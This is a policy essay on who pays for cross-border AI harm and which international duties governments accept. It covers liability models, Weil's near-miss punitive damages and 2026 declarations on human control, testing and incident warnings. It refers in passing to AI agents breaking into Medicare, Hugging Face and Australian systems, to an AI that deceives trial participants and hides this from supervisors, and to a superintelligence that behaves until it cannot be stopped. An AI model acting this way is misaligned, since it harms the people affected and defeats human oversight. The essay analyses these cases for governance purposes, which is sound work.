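In 2006 the International Law Commission followed its articles on preventing cross-border harm with eight principles on who should bear the loss if prevention fails. They combine parts of both models. The operator should pay without proof of fault and should carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, its industry should set up a common fund. If this money is not enough, the state of origin should make sure more is available. Foreign victims should also have access to that state's courts on the same terms as its own citizens.

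Applied to AI, these principles would mean that the US government should require developers to insure against harm abroad, let a factory owner from Porto sue in California as easily as one from Fresno, and make sure more money is available if the insurance runs out. The principles are not binding and, like the 2001 articles, focus on physical consequences, so they may not cover stolen data. But a leading state could adopt nearly all of them through ordinary legislation, without waiting for its rivals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends part of this approach for the United States, including strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

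### What AI could borrow

Tran compares nuclear liability with two schemes for faster emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people whom vaccines had injured without asking whether the manufacturer was at fault. They reached conflict zones and countries with weak courts, where a lawsuit would have been hopeless, and manufacturers could supply vaccines without fearing claims in dozens of countries. In financial crises, the International Monetary Fund gives governments a single institution through which to organise a rescue. Tran finds four features in these schemes that AI might borrow, and an objection to each:

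| Feature | What it would do for AI | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Spare victims from proving fault in systems they cannot inspect | May be unfair to careful developers and slow innovation |
| Compensation funds | Pay for harm that is slow, or hard to trace to one company | Need enough capital, and may use public money to subsidise private profit |
| Channelling | Give victims one defendant | That defendant may be too small to pay |
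| International risk pools | Spread losses that would overwhelm one country | Rival states may refuse to join |

Channelling, which places all liability on the operator, is the hardest part of nuclear liability law to apply to AI. A reactor has an obvious operator, usually a large one, but if a start-up in Vietnam runs a medical chatbot on an American model, either company could be considered the operator. Injured patients may get nothing if the start-up alone is liable, because it may not have the money to pay them, but making the American developer liable would hold it responsible for changes it never saw. One compromise would be to hold the developer liable while the model runs on its computers, and whoever runs the model liable after that. A developer could then escape liability by publishing the model's weights, so it should remain liable for harm it could have foreseen when it published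 them.

Tran also doubts that taxpayers should guarantee the compensation. Vaccines protected everyone, whereas companies develop AI mainly for profit, and they might take less care if the public covered their losses. Some scholars would make an exception where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A leading state that gets tax revenue and military power from frontier AI fits that exception fairly well.

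### A $10 billion accident

Suppose the blackout in Portugal causes $10 billion of damage, with $4 billion from deaths, injuries and broken equipment and $6 billion from lost business. Under present law, the victims might recover nothing. If they proved negligence but the court refused to compensate purely financial losses, they could recover at most $4 billion.

Under a rule like the one for space that covered all these losses, the United States would owe Portugal $10 billion, or about $29 for each American. The government could then try to recover the money from the developer. American law already requires private launch companies to insure against third-party claims, but caps the required coverage at $500 million. If the government required only that much coverage from the developer and sought nothing more from it, American taxpayers would bear $9.5 billion.

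If a worldwide AI treaty used the Paris Convention's minimum amounts, but in dollars, and capped the developer's liability at the first of them, the developer's insurers would pay $700 million, the US government $500 million and the member states together $300 million. The amended nuclear rules divide the member states' portion by a formula that gives 35% of the weight to a country's share of members' GDP and 65% to its share of their nuclear capacity. For AI, computing power could replace nuclear capacity. With about a quarter of the world's GDP and 72% of its AI compute, the United States would then pay about 56% of the $300 million (0.35 × 25% + 0.65 × 72%), or $167 million, and Portugal would contribute about $300,000 towards its own compensation.

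| Who bears the $10 billion | Space-type rule | Nuclear-type rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and its insurers | Nothing, unless the US government recovers some of it | $0.7 billion |
| US government | $10 billion at first | $0.67 billion |
| Other member states | Nothing | $0.13 billion |
| Victims in Portugal | Nothing | $8.5 billion |

The space-type rule is far better for Portugal, and it gives the US government a strong reason to supervise its companies. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, the government would save money by spending up to $100 million a year to prevent it. But if the government never made the developer repay it, the developer would have little financial reason to be careful.

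Larger amounts would fix most of the problems with the nuclear-type rule. Suppose the total were $10 billion, with the developer required to carry $500 million of insurance and five leading AI companies sharing the rest, as American reactor owners do. Each company would owe $1.9 billion, which it could probably afford, and would have a reason to watch how carefully the other four behaved.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

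A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the developer's expected loss is at most 1% of its own value, or $10 billion. If it cares only about money, it will go ahead whenever the expected profit is above $10 billion.

Liability for damages cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because no claimants, courts or money would remain. The company's leaders have a reason for caution because they would die too, but liability adds nothing to it. Making the state liable does not help, since the state would be gone as well. Liability could even draw attention away from the worst risks, because a company that must pay for small accidents but never for extinction has a financial reason to spend its safety budget on preventing the small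 accidents.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that when a company's AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

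This would make a company pay for a disaster while it still can, but $2 billion would be enough only if the company had been certain to face such a lawsuit. If a system that dangerous had only a 10% chance of causing a small, visible harm first, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, so an award that size might be uninsurable.

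The amount would also depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows. If each life is valued at $10 million, a figure American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. If a court decided that the test behind the Medicare breach had carried a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, OpenAI would owe $8 billion. It would owe $80 million at one in a billion and $800 billion at one in 100,000. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, and that any policy on AI risk relies on some such estimate. A jury would also know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a fair defence against people who prefer regulation, but experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of thousands, and their errors may not cancel out.

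American law would need large changes. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the drug trial, an award of nine times the ordinary damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of what Weil's calculation requires. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make most of the changes, but they could not override a constitutional limit.

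Huge penalties might also make companies hide near misses. A company that might owe $8 billion for what it found in its own logs would be tempted not to search them. The proposal therefore needs compulsory logging and reporting, with heavier penalties for concealment. A developer could also train its systems to avoid embarrassing small failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would discourage this by concentrating punitive damages on cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

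Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor persuade its investors to set aside enough capital could not deploy the system. An insurer might demand precautions that an optimistic founder would skip. The requirement should cover internal use, since the agents that broke into Medicare's website and Hugging Face were not public products. But an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it would worry about that risk only to the extent that it expected courts to award punitive damages after near misses.

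The proposal works least well for the danger that most worries many safety researchers, a superintelligence that behaves perfectly until it can no longer be stopped. Weil accepts that liability fails if developers do not expect warnings of this kind. He also accepts that liability does not stop companies from moving to countries with weaker laws, and suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments. The treaty would help the factory owner in Porto only if Portugal joined too.

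It is also unclear why all the punitive damages should go to the people who happened to be hurt. In the drug trial, each victim would receive 200 times their loss, while billions of people exposed to the same risk would get nothing. Courts could instead direct most of the award to an international fund for safety research and for victims who have nobody to sue.

Lawsuits would have much less effect on a superintelligence project run by a government. In *The Limits of Liability* (2024), Weil notes that the law shields many governments from such claims, and that officials respond more to politics than to having to pay damages. If the United States or China took over its leading laboratories, foreign victims would need a treaty like the one on satellites, in which states agreed to pay for harm themselves.

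## What governments accept and refuse

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many governments now agree that people must stay in control of AI, and some also want testing before release, warnings about accidents and international checks. But hardly any have accepted a duty that another state could enforce.

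### Who signed what

Finland and Norway led the largest joint statement, published on 21 September as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and another signatory was the president of the European Commission. Aguirre (2026) credits the statement to 22 countries in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan are among the countries represented. No Latin American leader signed, and neither did the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. The statement remains open to others.

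Six governments signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four research and campaign groups. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are absent.

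Two further proposals have no signatories yet. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to pursue it. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.

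| Text | Who has accepted it | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | The United States and China | Probably not |
| Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies and four other groups | No |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Not yet drafted |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Not yet agreed |

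The Call for Control gives leading states no more duties than others. Its three requests go to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN members in general. The Paris Call comes slightly closer to giving leading states extra duties, because its signatories affirm that everyone involved in AI is accountable "based on their role in this ecosystem". A state that hosts frontier developers has a larger role than one that hosts none, but the phrase does not single such states out, and it applies to companies too. The declaration also refers to "common responsibility", whereas climate law usually refers to "common but differentiated" responsibilities.

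The G20 is the most promising of these forums in one respect, since the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the Manchester Compact, and G20 declarations are not legally binding.

### Human control

Governments most readily accept the duty to keep AI under human control. The signatories of the Call for Control declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Xi Jinping called for the same during talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the same talks, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

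The US government accepts human control over weapons. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen.

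It is unclear which military decisions Trump and Xi agreed should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would let an AI system carry out a small cyberattack by itself, which could escalate, particularly if the victim thinks a person ordered it.

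Neither version would do much to prevent a company from losing control of a superintelligence. Even if a general personally approved every missile launch, a laboratory could still train a model that its staff could not reliably stop. To keep control of frontier AI, a government would have to decide when developers must isolate a model, shut it down or not build it. The Call for Control leaves those decisions open, which helps to explain why so many leaders could sign it.

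### Testing before release

The Call for Control asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. The request is odd because only governments can make testing mandatory. The 20 countries could do so in their own markets. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands already apply the EU's AI Act, which requires testing of the most capable models, but most of the others have no equivalent law.

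In the Paris Call, signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and to accept independent evaluation. The commitment to comply helps only where such standards exist. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have now endorsed outside testing in front of foreign governments. Aguirre reports that their chief executives also asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards in September. This makes it harder for the US government to say that testing would cripple its industry.

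The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) calls testing before deployment the strongest point of convergence among the leading states. It cites the voluntary American scheme, Chinese technical standards, and frameworks from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Emirati company G42. It also says several governments are converging on about 10^26 training operations as the threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny.

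These examples show that officials and engineers in different countries worry about similar dangers, but the examples are weak evidence of a shared duty. G42 and the Shanghai AI Lab are not governments, the Chinese standards are guidance, and the American order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States and China have agreed only to exchange information. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

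A rule about release would also miss systems still in training and internal tests like the one behind the Medicare breach. The Paris Call partly addresses this by applying safety standards "across the model lifecycle". Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to license systems before development as well as before release, halt AI that improves itself, and keep out of their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Any country could adopt the last measure without American or Chinese consent. The EU could use it effectively, but Kenya would have less leverage because a company would lose little revenue by leaving its market.

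### Warning other states

Warning other countries is a smaller burden on a leading state than testing or limits on development, and governments already have a treaty to copy, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. European governments had lost nearly three days in which they could have checked milk and warned people to stay indoors.

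Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks that summer. It opened for signature in September and took effect in October. Its main rules are short:

- A state must act if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and this could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The rule covers private facilities under the state's jurisdiction as well as its own.
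- It must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where.
- It must then promptly send information that helps them limit the damage, such as the cause, the amount released, the weather and the likely path of the fallout, and answer their questions.
- Every member must name a contact point, and the contact points must be available at all hours.

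The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined the convention, even during the Cold War. They could accept it because it did not set rules for how they ran their reactors or open the reactors to inspection.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has weaknesses that an AI version should avoid. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it matters to other countries. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both opted out of the procedures for taking disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were responsible. The amounts were too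 small to endanger people in Europe, so Russia may not have had to report the release. An AI developer's government could likewise decide that an intrusion was too minor to report.

Other states can measure radiation themselves but have no comparable way to detect a careful AI agent, so they depend even more on being warned. Warnings about intrusions also need a different trigger from warnings about reactor accidents. A sensible trigger would be that an AI system has entered or damaged computers in another state without permission, or that a developer has lost control of a system able to do so. Under the 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, states should already warn each other of emergencies, but the articles are not a treaty and may not cover software.

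### The US–China channel

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two countries needed to work together as the "two leading AI powers", for the common welfare of the international community. This is one of the few official statements that link leadership in AI to a special role, but the spokesperson did not promise other countries anything specific.

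Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced only that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical but says "AI".

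Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline, names the offices that will run the channel or lists what a warning should contain. Bessent described the channel more ambitiously in November, as a direct way for governments to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither announcement commits a government to use it.

The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) accurately compares the U.S.-China channel on AI to a nuclear hotline. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was only a means of sending messages. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could start a nuclear war. The United States and China have so far announced something like the 1963 agreement for AI, with no comparable duty to notify each other of incidents.

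If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, an early warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But each government has reasons to stay silent. A warning may reveal how an agent escaped, which systems are vulnerable or how advanced a secret project is, and the other government may not believe it.

Past channels between the US and China have also been fragile. Asia Society notes that an AI dialogue that began in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the US administration changed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Yet China has refused military contact at times of tension, when a warning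 about AI would matter most. It suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Would any rule have helped Australia?

Probably no rule in force today would have brought Australia the news sooner:

| Rule | Why it would not have helped |
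|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Companies report only critical safety incidents, and to California |
| New York's RAISE Act | It takes effect in January 2027, and reports go to New York |
| EU AI Act | Reports go to European authorities, and the Act may not cover an internal test |
| 1986 nuclear convention | It covers only radioactive material |
| US–China channel | Australia is not part of it |
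| Paris Call | It has no deadline, and Australia did not sign it |

Data breach laws usually require the breached organisation to report the breach, so they do not help when that organisation has not noticed the breach.

A better reporting rule would have cut the 92-day wait by less than half. GCSP recommends a reporting window of about 72 hours, like New York's. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia directly within three days of finding the intrusion, instead of taking 29, the wait would have fallen to 66 days. A contact point like those in the 1986 convention could then have passed the warning to ministers within hours instead of nine days, cutting the wait to about 57 days.

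A duty to report cannot remove the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because developers cannot report what they have not found. Governments would also have to make developers check their agents' logs promptly. With weekly checks and both of the other reforms, Australia would have waited less than two weeks.

Australia could adopt some of these rules itself, such as requiring any AI company doing business there to report intrusions into Australian systems. OpenAI has staff in the country whom a regulator could serve with a fine. The Call for Control, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed shortly before publicly disclosing the breach, asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". But a small country might struggle to enforce such a law against a company with no local office, and only the developer's own government could easily inspect the logs.

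### International verification

Governments can keep testing and warnings under national control. Verification is much harder for them to accept because it lets outsiders check whether a government and its companies are doing what they promised.

The Call for Control asks UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Guterres wants independent oversight and Burnham wants independent checks, but neither proposal yet specifies who would send inspectors or whether they could enter a laboratory. The Paris Call's signatories promise comparable evaluation methods and a public repository for non-sensitive findings. These would help a government such as Kenya's understand the results of other people's tests, but not check that the developer had tested the right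 model.

The United States opposes global control of AI outright. In the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

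One reason the American government gives is that heavy regulation slows innovation, and that a slower United States might lose its lead to China. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that centralised control could help tyrants, and that each nation should govern AI for itself.

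The fear of tyranny is a serious objection to an international body that could approve or stop every large AI project, because that body would have enormous power and authoritarian governments would have seats on it. But it is a poor objection to an agency that only checked test results or passed on warnings. National independence also means less to a country such as Australia, whose own laws did not stop an American company's agent. The United States does not reject international verification on principle. In 2025 Trump offered at the UN to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

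China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Giving the UN this role appeals to governments that resent American control of chips and models. It also suits China, which has many supporters in the General Assembly and a veto in the Security Council. But China insists on respect for national sovereignty, which it could invoke to keep inspectors out of its AI laboratories. Its support for the UN is therefore better evidence that it accepts shared rule-making than that it would accept verification.

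Many African, Asian and Latin American governments want both a say in the rules for AI and access to the technology. GCSP observes that India and many other countries of the Global South judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in 2025. That July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for governance centred on the UN and for fair access to AI. Equitable access, control and accountability were prominent themes of the 2026 General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

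The Call for Control partly reflects these demands. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They do not say who should pay for this. A bargain that offered more benefits might win more support, because a government that expects only restrictions from an international agency has little reason to defend it against American opposition.

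### Emerging law or political concern?

A customary rule needs consistent practice and a sense of legal obligation, and most of the 2026 statements provide little of either. Their signatories "call for" testing and "explore" verification, as people naturally would if they wanted a rule that does not yet exist. The Call for Control says that states must develop and use AI in line with international law, but this assumes that existing law applies to AI and adds no new duty.

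The missing countries matter more than their number suggests. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice said that a new customary rule needs support from the states whose interests it specially affects. For frontier AI, those surely include the United States and China, though countries exposed to the danger could claim to be specially affected too. A state that consistently objects while a rule is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it. Kratsios's speeches would help the United States argue that it has consistently objected to a duty to accept international oversight.

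Nuclear weapons offer a discouraging precedent. The UN General Assembly passed many resolutions declaring their use illegal, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice found that these did not establish a ban under customary international law, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Leaders of 20 countries carry much less weight than those majorities did.

The duty to warn is closer to law than the other duties because it already has a basis in *Corfu Channel* and the 2001 articles. If the United States and China regularly warned each other through their communication channel, and said they were legally required to, other states could cite this as evidence that the duty covers AI. A few messages sent as a courtesy would be much weaker evidence.

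The statements could also acquire legal force indirectly. Courts judging due diligence under the no-harm rule may look at what careful governments do. Once enough of them require developers to test dangerous models and check logs, a leading state that requires neither will find it harder to call its own efforts reasonable, even if it never signed anything. That argument will depend on governments passing and enforcing such laws, and so far most of the Call for Control's signatories have only asked for them.
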